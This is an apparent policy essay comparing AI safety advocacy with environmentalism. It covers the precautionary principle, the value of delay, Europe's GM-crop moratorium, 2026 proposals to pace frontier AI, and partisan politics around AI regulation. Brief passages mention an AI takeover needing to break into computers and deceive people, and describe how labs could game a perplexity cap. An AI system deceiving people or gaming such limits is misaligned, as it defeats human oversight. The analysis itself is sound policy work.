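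The comparison fits much better from Brower's view of nuclear power. He saw the reactor itself as the hazard because it produced waste that would last for half a million years, helped nuclear weapons spread, and powered the growth he opposed. To him, Siri looked like someone helping the industry find a better site for a dangerous machine. Many campaigners for a pause see Anthropic's safety researchers the same way. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, as Brower left the Sierra Club, but unlike him they went on to build the disputed technology themselves, at a competing lab.

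Sierra Club members also had little personal stake in PG&E. Safety advocates have friends, careers and sometimes fortunes in the labs, and Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. This makes it easy to suspect the motives of anyone who defends the company. City AM quotes Coxon's less cynical explanation, that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. Someone could sincerely believe that and still be wrong, whether or not they own shares.

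The social process looks similar. Public statements now make people declare a side, and researchers who resign can join campaign groups. Criticism of the labs is also becoming tied to other issues, such as military contracts and the political power of large companies. If the pattern continues, safety advocates may find it hard to say that one lab has improved, just as many green groups found it hard to welcome an existing reactor that produced almost no carbon.

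AI labs are not yet to safety advocates what nuclear power was to environmentalists. The July index from Tegmark's institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Four months later, Tegmark signed the statement against Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe enough.

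## When should a risky technology wait?

Some campaigners now want frontier labs to prove that stronger models will be safe before training them, much as anti-nuclear campaigners in 1971 demanded proof that reactors would be safe. Both demands are versions of the precautionary principle, but so are some much milder demands, and people who say they support precaution can still disagree about a particular reactor, crop or AI model.

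### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of West German clean-air policy in the 1970s, not, as Andreessen claims, out of an effort to stop civilian nuclear power.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for inaction but requires little, because a government can always decide that a measure costs too much. Governments had already acted in this spirit in 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole in the ozone layer.

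In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement covers any activity that threatens health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. It doesn't mention cost, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Drug regulation already works roughly this way, since a company has to show that a drug is safe enough before selling it.

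The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including caution. A regulator who keeps an unproven drug off the market protects people from its side effects, but patients whom the drug would have saved will die. Nobody has proved the ban safe, so the principle forbids the ban too. Germany's nuclear exit, for example, removed the risk of an accident but added coal smoke. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they focus on one vivid risk at a time and treat the status quo as harmless.

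The Wingspread group partly anticipated this by asking decision makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel gives a fuller reply based on proportionality. He argues that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If anything that could credibly kill a great many people fails the test, a new virus experiment may fail while a ban on it passes. Among the precautions that pass, the regulator should choose the least costly. In similar guidance from 2000, the European Commission also tells governments to review their measures as the science develops. Proportionality keeps the precautionary principle from contradicting itself, but brings it much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

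The other common reply limits the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner says it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the other options could lead to something unacceptable, and people care little about possible gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

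Advanced AI arguably meets the first two conditions, since experts' estimates of the chance of doom differ so widely. The third is harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about cures for cancer. Waiting may also have an unacceptable worst case. Dario Amodei, for example, fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first.

### What waiting is worth

When rough probabilities are available, arithmetic is more useful than either version of the principle. Suppose a new technology is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Deploying it now is worth:

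**0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1**

Never deploying it is worth 0, so a choice between now and never would favour never. But suppose that waiting costs 1 and reveals which kind of technology it is. People can then deploy it if it is safe and drop it if it is not:

**0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8**

If the chance of harm is only 0.1% and waiting reveals nothing, deploying now is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89. Deploying later is worth 8.89, so the delay loses 1 and gains nothing.

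| Choice | 10% chance of harm, waiting reveals the truth | 0.1% chance of harm, waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −1 | 9.89 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 8.89 |

Tests are rarely perfect, but an imperfect test can still justify waiting. If testing in the first case exposed only half of unsafe technologies, waiting would still be worth 3. If it exposed fewer than a fifth, never deploying would be better. Test results aren't always worth waiting for, either. With a 0.1% chance of harm, waiting would be worth 8.99 even with a perfect test, which is less than deploying now.

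Waiting also loses much of its value when people can undo a mistake. If they could withdraw an unsafe technology after losing only 5, deploying now would be worth 8.5, more than waiting. Precaution is therefore worthwhile when the harm is irreversible, reasonably likely, and of a kind that people can learn about before it happens. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic argument in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but it is hard to restore a canyon after flooding it for a reservoir.

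### Europe's stop on genetically modified crops

By 1998 the European Union had approved a few genetically modified (GM) crops, including MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. It then approved no new GM crop for food or farming until May 2004. Mad cow disease had recently shown Europeans that officials could be badly wrong about food, and many shoppers did not want GM products. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU never declared a moratorium in law, but it left applications undecided.

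The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving GM crops. Three years later, a WTO panel ruled against the EU. Its main objection to the moratorium was that the EU had failed to reach decisions, causing "undue delay" in its own approval procedure. The EU had started approving products again by then. The panel also ruled against national bans in six countries, because their governments had not based them on proper risk assessments despite having enough evidence to do so. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the precautionary principle was part of international law.

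Britain did learn something by delaying GM crops. Companies agreed to hold off commercial planting while researchers tested crops that tolerate weedkiller. For each crop, they split about 60 fields in two, sowed GM seed in one half and an ordinary variety in the other, and counted the weeds and insects. The GM beet and spring rape had fewer weeds, which meant fewer seeds for birds and fewer bees and butterflies. The GM maize had more weeds and insects than ordinary maize, partly because farmers treated ordinary maize with an especially harsh weedkiller. The spraying caused these differences, not the inserted genes, so a rule about weedkillers would have addressed the problem more directly than a ban on GM crops.

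Later evidence about safety was mostly reassuring. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies of Sciences review of about 900 studies, found no good evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than other food. It also found no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster, and it called weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkiller a major problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies and reported more favourable results. On average, farmers who adopted GM crops used 37% less pesticide, harvested 22% more and made 68% more profit. But the gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers may have missed less than these averages suggest.

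*Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates that if Europe grew GM crops as widely as the United States does, emissions would fall by about 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5% of the EU's farm emissions. Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute. Most of the estimated reduction comes from higher European yields sparing land elsewhere, and critics of ecomodernism doubt that higher yields reliably do this. Europe's resistance to GM crops also did harm elsewhere. Zambia's government refused GM maize as food aid during a shortage in 2002, partly because it worried about exports to Europe.

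Despite this evidence, the wait continued for most European farmers. A 2015 law let EU member states ban GM crops without showing that they were dangerous, and more than half did. MON 810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain, although European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya.

The first few years of the stop look defensible, because they produced field trials and labelling rules, and Europeans probably lost little by waiting. The later years are much harder to justify on safety grounds, because governments rarely changed their positions as evidence accumulated. Europe could also watch the United States, where people were eating GM food the whole time and any serious harm would probably have shown up first. If an AI system escaped human control, no country could count on being able to watch from a distance.

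### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

Amodei and more than 1,000 other AI workers signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause, but these workers asked only for the means to slow down. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", which is almost exactly Arrow and Fisher's argument. Their request follows the Rio approach, in which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prepare.

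The signatories also included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who cited competition as the reason they did not just slow down. A lab that slows on its own loses ground whatever the others do, even if every lab would prefer to slow together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this view was spreading among the industry's leaders.

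Anthropic then unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

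The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will hardly affect the pace. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because the company's other research continues, so the next model can start late and still benefit from what its researchers learn in the meantime.

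That estimate measures the delay's effect on the pace, not what Anthropic gains from the delay. The company could gain six weeks of work on making its model weights harder to steal, for example. As in the earlier example, the main question is whether Anthropic learns enough to change its decision about training the model, and outsiders can't easily tell.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. He suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group and finds that a 60-day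 wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for more time. In September he wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Research would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how much researchers can learn in a year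 and whether China would use that year to catch up.

### A number for the limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, which is close to Wingspread's burden of proof. By contrast, Amodei's proposed law would let a government block a model if it posed an unacceptable risk.

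*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism seems too harsh if someone independent decides when a limit may rise, but fair if the labs decide for themselves.

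OpenAI's suggested yardstick comes from its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen before:

**perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next**

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In practice the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

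*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, models would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level, but at the new rate they would take about four months.

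Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is useful for research but doubts that it would make a good limit, because it covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much this omission matters by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. While the limit is in place, labs could also develop better training methods to use when it rises.

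Some data support the objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models. If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Labs could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow some progress and give labs a first shared standard to improve on. They would prefer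 that it also restrict improvements in training methods, which could otherwise accumulate and cause a jump in capability once the limit rose.

According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate targets of 2°C and then 1.5°C focused attention and gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to. But many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered.

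A perplexity limit could easily mislead people in the same way, since nobody knows which value is dangerous. A lab can also stay within the limit by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The temperature targets don't have this weakness, because the world's temperature reflects emissions from every source, including any that a country moves from power stations to cars. Kaplan is right that perplexity would make a poor sole limit, but that is a reason to add other limits rather than to have none.

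### The lives that delay would cost

Accelerationists object to any limit that slows AI. Andreessen thinks AI can fix common causes of death such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so he measures every delay in lives lost. People who want to slow AI down take this seriously too. Amodei (2026) asks for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

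The disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 30 million more deaths. That is a little under 0.4% of the roughly eight billion people alive. If the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, it prevents more deaths than it causes, in expectation. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, it prevents 8 million deaths in expectation, fewer than the 30 million it causes.

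The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for waiting if extinction is the danger. It also assumes that delay lowers the risk, but delay might raise it if a careful lab waits while a careless one continues. Still, the calculation shows that Andreessen's argument is not enough on its own. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, and that delaying a year for research would cut it to 9%, should accept the delay even on his terms. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy, yet he comes close to applying the strong version of it, because he treats the harm from delay as decisive without considering what delay might prevent.

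### Adaptation and resilience

Many climate campaigners once disliked talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls or planting drought-tolerant crops. They feared that people who expected to cope with warming would stop trying to prevent it. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but *Notes from the other existential risk* describes adaptation as still underfunded and late to arrive in many of the places that needed it most.

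The fear had some basis, because fossil fuel companies do gain if voters think they can live comfortably with a warmer climate. But the planet was going to warm somewhat whatever governments did, so people needed protection from heat and floods anyway. Cutting emissions also makes adaptation easier, since a sea wall costs less when the sea rises less.

The AI counterpart is societal resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restricting who can build powerful models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues for resilience alongside controls on AI's development and spread, because those controls also block good uses and become harder to maintain as more developers can build advanced systems. It says society should prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks, this could mean fixing software faster and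 keeping backups that attackers can't reach.

This argument is persuasive for harms that come as many small or medium-sized incidents, such as fraud and hacking, because people can learn from one attack before the next. The safety camp's worst fear, human extinction, is different because no one would be left to repair the damage. Still, some defences against fraud and hacking would also make an AI takeover harder, because a system trying to seize power would probably need to break into computers and deceive people.

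Better defences also reduce the advantage of waiting. Suppose that, in the first example, they cut the loss an unsafe technology causes from 100 to 20. Deploying now would then be worth 7, against 8 for waiting. If they cut the loss below 10, deploying now would be better. But hospitals and power companies need time to install better defences, and slowing AI down is one way to give them that time.

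## Why did environmentalism become partisan, and will AI?

Waiting periods, limits on capability and public money for better defences mostly need laws, and laws are harder to pass once a party opposes the cause behind them. This happened to environmentalism in the United States. In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to spend more on the environment. In a 2023 Gallup poll covering 24 issues, the gap between the parties was widest on two, health care and whether to prioritize protecting the environment or developing energy.

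Political scientists call it partisan sorting when support for a cause comes to follow party lines. In a 2024 report, summarised in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Jeffrey Heninger tries to explain how this happened to environmentalism.

### Heninger's account

Heninger thinks the split began around 1990, rather than with the 1980 election of Ronald Reagan, who wanted less regulation and less spending. Under Reagan, the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and his administration did much to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally abroad, warned the UN about climate change in 1989. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the UN's framework treaty on climate change without recording how each senator voted.

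Climate scientists first became close to the Democrats when the Reagan administration cut funding for climate research and Al Gore, then a young congressman, led hearings against the cuts and won a partial reversal. Gore had learned about global warming from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study it. Environmental groups took up global warming in earnest after the drought and fires of 1988. It suited them because people who wanted to save forests, conserve energy or clean the air could all present their proposals as ways to reduce carbon dioxide. The groups worked with Gore and, according to Heninger, never seriously looked for a rising Republican counterpart. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed the ticket.

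Opponents were organising too. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and politicians before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published doubts about the science. The Marshall Institute published its first sceptical work in 1991, but most of the others had no public position on climate change until about 1996. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over in those five years.

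Instead, Democrats proposed two policies that were easy to attack. The first was Clinton's 1993 energy tax, known as the BTU tax after the British thermal unit, a measure of heat. It would have taxed energy rather than carbon, so nuclear plants and dams would have paid it, but solar, wind and geothermal power were exempt. The administration tried to win votes by exempting particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions too. It eventually settled for a small tax on petrol. In 1994, some members of Congress lost their seats partly because they had supported the energy tax, and Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Gun control and Newt Gingrich's national campaign also contributed to the Republican victory.

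The second was the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997 the Senate resolved unanimously that it would reject any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, which then produced that kind of treaty. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. His administration had campaigned hard to build support, but overall opinion barely changed between surveys taken before and after the campaign. Strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

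### What the polls show

Heninger's best evidence that the split was avoidable comes from other countries. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich economies whether they would change how they live and work to limit the effects of climate change. In seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, left and right gave much the same answers. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as wide as the next largest. France and South Korea have fierce party conflict on other subjects, and Heninger found no correlation between general partisanship and division over climate across the 14 countries for which he had both measures.

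The other evidence is when the parties diverged. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, Aaron McCright and colleagues tracked from 1974 to 2012 the share of each party who thought the government spent too little on the environment. In the late 1970s Democrats were about ten points more likely to think so. Concern then rose in both parties, but faster among Republicans, and by the end of the 1980s the gap had closed. Over the next twenty years the Democratic share stayed roughly level while the Republican share fell steeply. When Gallup asked whether global warming would seriously threaten people's own way of life, the gap between the parties grew from about 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

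These surveys measure different things. Someone can stop wanting the government to spend more without caring less about the environment, and Heninger notes that support for public spending in general fell in the early 1990s. But that decline can't explain why only one party's answers changed so much.

### Did partisanship cost the movement anything?

Heninger argues that the partisan split brought environmentalists neither more public support nor more laws. Public support was flat or falling while the split opened. He compiled the major environmental statutes listed by two research services of Congress, along with their important amendments and forerunners, and found that most date from the 1960s to the 1980s. Similarly, the Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four that the Senate never ratified.

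Presidents have also kept reversing one another on climate agreements. Clinton negotiated Kyoto and George W. Bush abandoned it; Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, and Joe Biden rejoined.

The count of laws is suggestive but weaker evidence than the polls. A successful movement would run out of basic laws to pass, such as a first clean air law, even if everyone still agreed with it. Heninger tried to allow for this by counting amendments, but he counts a narrow amendment the same as a law that reorganised an industry. Environmentalists may also have turned to climate change just as their easier problems were running out. Cutting carbon dioxide threatens far more of the economy than banning a few chemicals, so even a bipartisan movement would probably have found it hard.

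### Was it the industry's fault?

Many readers objected that Heninger gave too little weight to fossil fuel companies. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* blames the companies for spending decades and billions of dollars to make climate change look like a left-wing concern. It adds that the usual remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. Heninger agrees that the companies deserve more blame than the environmentalists, but he concentrates on the movement's choices because activists can change those.

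That is a good reason to write advice about the movement's choices, but it doesn't show that those choices made much difference. Most of the countries without a gap between left and right produce little oil or gas, which is a problem for Heninger here. Canada and Australia, which export a lot of fossil fuel, were among the ten economies where left and right differed. But so were Germany and Sweden, which don't export much, so fossil fuel wealth isn't the whole explanation either.

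Industry money also explains the opposition better than it explains why one party led it. Before the 1990s fossil fuel companies had only a slight preference for Republicans, and a company that wants to block a law can pay politicians on both sides. The partisan gap kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition closed and after newspapers stopped treating the basic science as an open question around 2003. By then voters were probably taking their cues from party leaders, who no longer needed much encouragement from the industry.

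### Was everything becoming partisan?

American parties have moved apart on many issues, and people have changed parties to match their views. But the parties moved much further apart on the environment than on the average issue, so these general trends don't fully explain the split. The direction of the change also matters. Suppose two parties each have 100 people, 70 of whom want more environmental spending. If 20 of the Republican supporters swap places with 20 of the Democratic opponents, Republican support falls to 50% and Democratic support rises to 90%. Nobody has changed their mind, and total support is unchanged.

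In the real data, Democratic support hardly rose, and total support fell. So either many Republicans changed their minds, or new Republicans started out less concerned than existing ones. Some voters could still have swapped parties if a general decline in support for spending hid the resulting rise among Democrats.

Distrust of academics is a third possible explanation. Professors leaned left in the 1980s, though much less than they do now, and Heninger finds little evidence that climate scientists in particular did. Two polls in swing states in 2011 found that Republicans and Democrats who knew little about climate change held similar views. Among people who knew more, Democrats were more worried and Republicans less, so simple ignorance of the science doesn't seem to explain the split. People who follow politics closely learn what their party thinks as well as what scientists think, and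 Republicans may have learned to distrust experts.

### The published review

In a mock referee's report on Heninger's work, the reviewer accepts that the split occurred and finds it somewhat convincing that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame. But the reviewer argues that Heninger documents what politicians did while giving hardly any evidence about choices that environmental groups made, or about Republicans who would have worked with them. The reviewer also objects that Heninger rules out other explanations one at a time and keeps the one that is left, which is a risky way to explain a complicated historical change. The reviewer's rival theory is that conflict was inevitable once governments proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies. Governments did so in the 1990s, so this theory fits the timing as well as Heninger's does.

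The reviewer also objects that the argument seems to need environmentalists to produce a Republican Al Gore. Two possible candidates were Newt Gingrich, a former Sierra Club member who later co-wrote a book urging conservatives to protect nature, and John McCain, who sponsored a bill to cap emissions. But Gingrich won the House partly by opposing the energy tax, which is awkward for Heninger because it shows that a politician who cares about nature may still attack the other party's tax to win seats.

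Heninger has shown that nothing in conservatism required Republicans to oppose climate policy, but not that environmentalists could have prevented that opposition. Looking for a Republican partner early would have taken little effort, so it was still worth trying. This is a more modest lesson than the one he draws.

Some AI safety advocates reject the comparison for a different reason. They point out that climate change is a worldwide problem, that the main parties in many countries agree about it, and that emissions forecasts improved despite polarisation in the United States. On this view, American polarisation is a minor local problem whose importance Americans overestimate.

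The objection is fair for climate but weaker for AI. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so other countries could make a lot of progress without it. But it is home to most of the leading AI labs, and no other government can regulate them as directly. If safe AI is cheap, companies may adopt it as utilities adopted solar panels, whatever the parties think. If it is expensive, someone will have to require it, and American partisanship could then do more damage than it did to climate policy.

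### The fight over state AI laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws has been the clearest test so far of how the parties divide over AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Only Republicans voted for the bill, which means few members were voting mainly on AI.

The Senate changed the measure into a threat to withhold money from states that regulated AI, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. All 47 Democrats and independents and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted for removal. Justen describes the opposition as a "horseshoe coalition", in which Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul took the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

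The vote count exaggerates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the measure's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The rest agreed that states should keep their power to regulate AI, which is much easier than agreeing on what the regulations should say. Still, a Republican Senate rejected a policy that the tech right and parts of a Republican White House wanted. By the late 1990s, a climate vote like that would have been hard to find.

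Supporters of preemption tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the idea, and the attempt failed. In December Trump signed an executive order instead. As Justen explains, the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules, and directed two federal agencies to work on national standards that would override state ones. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable" and accused the "tech bros" of driving Trump's base away from him.

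Federal AI policy was already starting to change with elections, as environmental policy does. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and the next president could revoke Trump's just as easily. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The staff mostly disliked regulation in general and anything associated with Biden, and were waiting to hear the administration's position. If that is typical, a clear signal from the party's leaders could move many Republicans quickly, in either direction.

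### The AI super PACs

The AI industry has also organised faster than the oil companies did. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation, started in August 2025, before Congress had passed any major law on AI safety. Its backers want one national framework to replace state rules, and they want to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules (The Next Web, *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms*, 2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) calls it a $140 million network.

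Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and is led by a Democrat and a Republican. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Both networks have one arm for each party, so neither is trying to make AI a partisan issue. Most of their advertising doesn't mention AI. By August researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from the industry's super PACs, and most were about something else, according to Arizona Capitol Times. Voters who saw them learned little about where their party stood on AI.

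The biggest contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against calling the result a simple win for industry money, and noted that the spending had made AI a more visible issue.

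In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in November. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) recounts how her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

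Some counts make the losses look worse than they were. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But Stan puts the AI groups' share of the $250 million at $79 million, and they had put little of that into close races, so the count mostly reflects crypto's results. The groups' many victories also mean little, because, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out, they went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win.

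The election result also reflected more than voters' views on AI. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and took Republican Senate seats even in Texas and Kansas. Amid those gains, most Republicans in close races lost, whether they had help from Leading the Future, Public First or neither. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. That anger crossed party lines, since voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. But Andrews showed that a Democrat could use it against a Republican, and other candidates will have noticed.

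### Which party is the industry's?

Donors linked to AI companies have given to both parties. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists direct contributions of $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. It lists ten Republicans and ten Democrats in races without AI super PAC money, and the Republicans received 58% of the roughly $2 million given to these candidates.

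This is less reassuring than it sounds, because fossil fuel companies also had only a slight Republican lean in the 1980s, and it grew once one party became much more useful to them. Elon Musk, who controls a frontier lab and is the AI industry's largest donor, gave more than $445 million to Republican causes in this election cycle, over five times what all the AI super PACs spent. He has many political interests besides AI, but voters and politicians may not separate them.

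The safety camp is similarly exposed. Public First gets much of its money from Anthropic and its employees, so a politician who dislikes Anthropic has a reason to distrust the whole cause. Because most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races lost, the next Congress will have fewer Republicans who owe safety advocates anything.

### What voters in each party think

Voters had not divided much by party over AI in 2025, when Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The partisan gap on climate was never much smaller than that, even at its narrowest around 1990.

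Republicans and Democrats differed more on regulation. In 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with only 36% of Democrats. That 18-point gap is slightly wider than the one Gallup found in 1997 on the threat from global warming, but the two are not equivalent, because trust in the country to regulate something partly reflects trust in the president, who was a Republican in 2025. If the gap reverses under a Democratic president, it was mostly about who held the office. A growing gap on whether AI is dangerous at all would be a much worse sign, because disagreement of that kind made the division over climate so hard to repair.

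These polls came before the super PAC campaigns, the election and most of the startling AI results of 2026. They show that the parties were equally worried at the start of this period, but not whether they still are.

### Is this 1990 again?

Among voters, AI is roughly where climate change was around 1990. Concern is high in both parties, and no politician is as closely identified with AI safety as Gore was with the climate. Republicans such as Hawley also publicly oppose the AI industry, whereas few prominent Republicans publicly opposed the oil companies by the mid-1990s.

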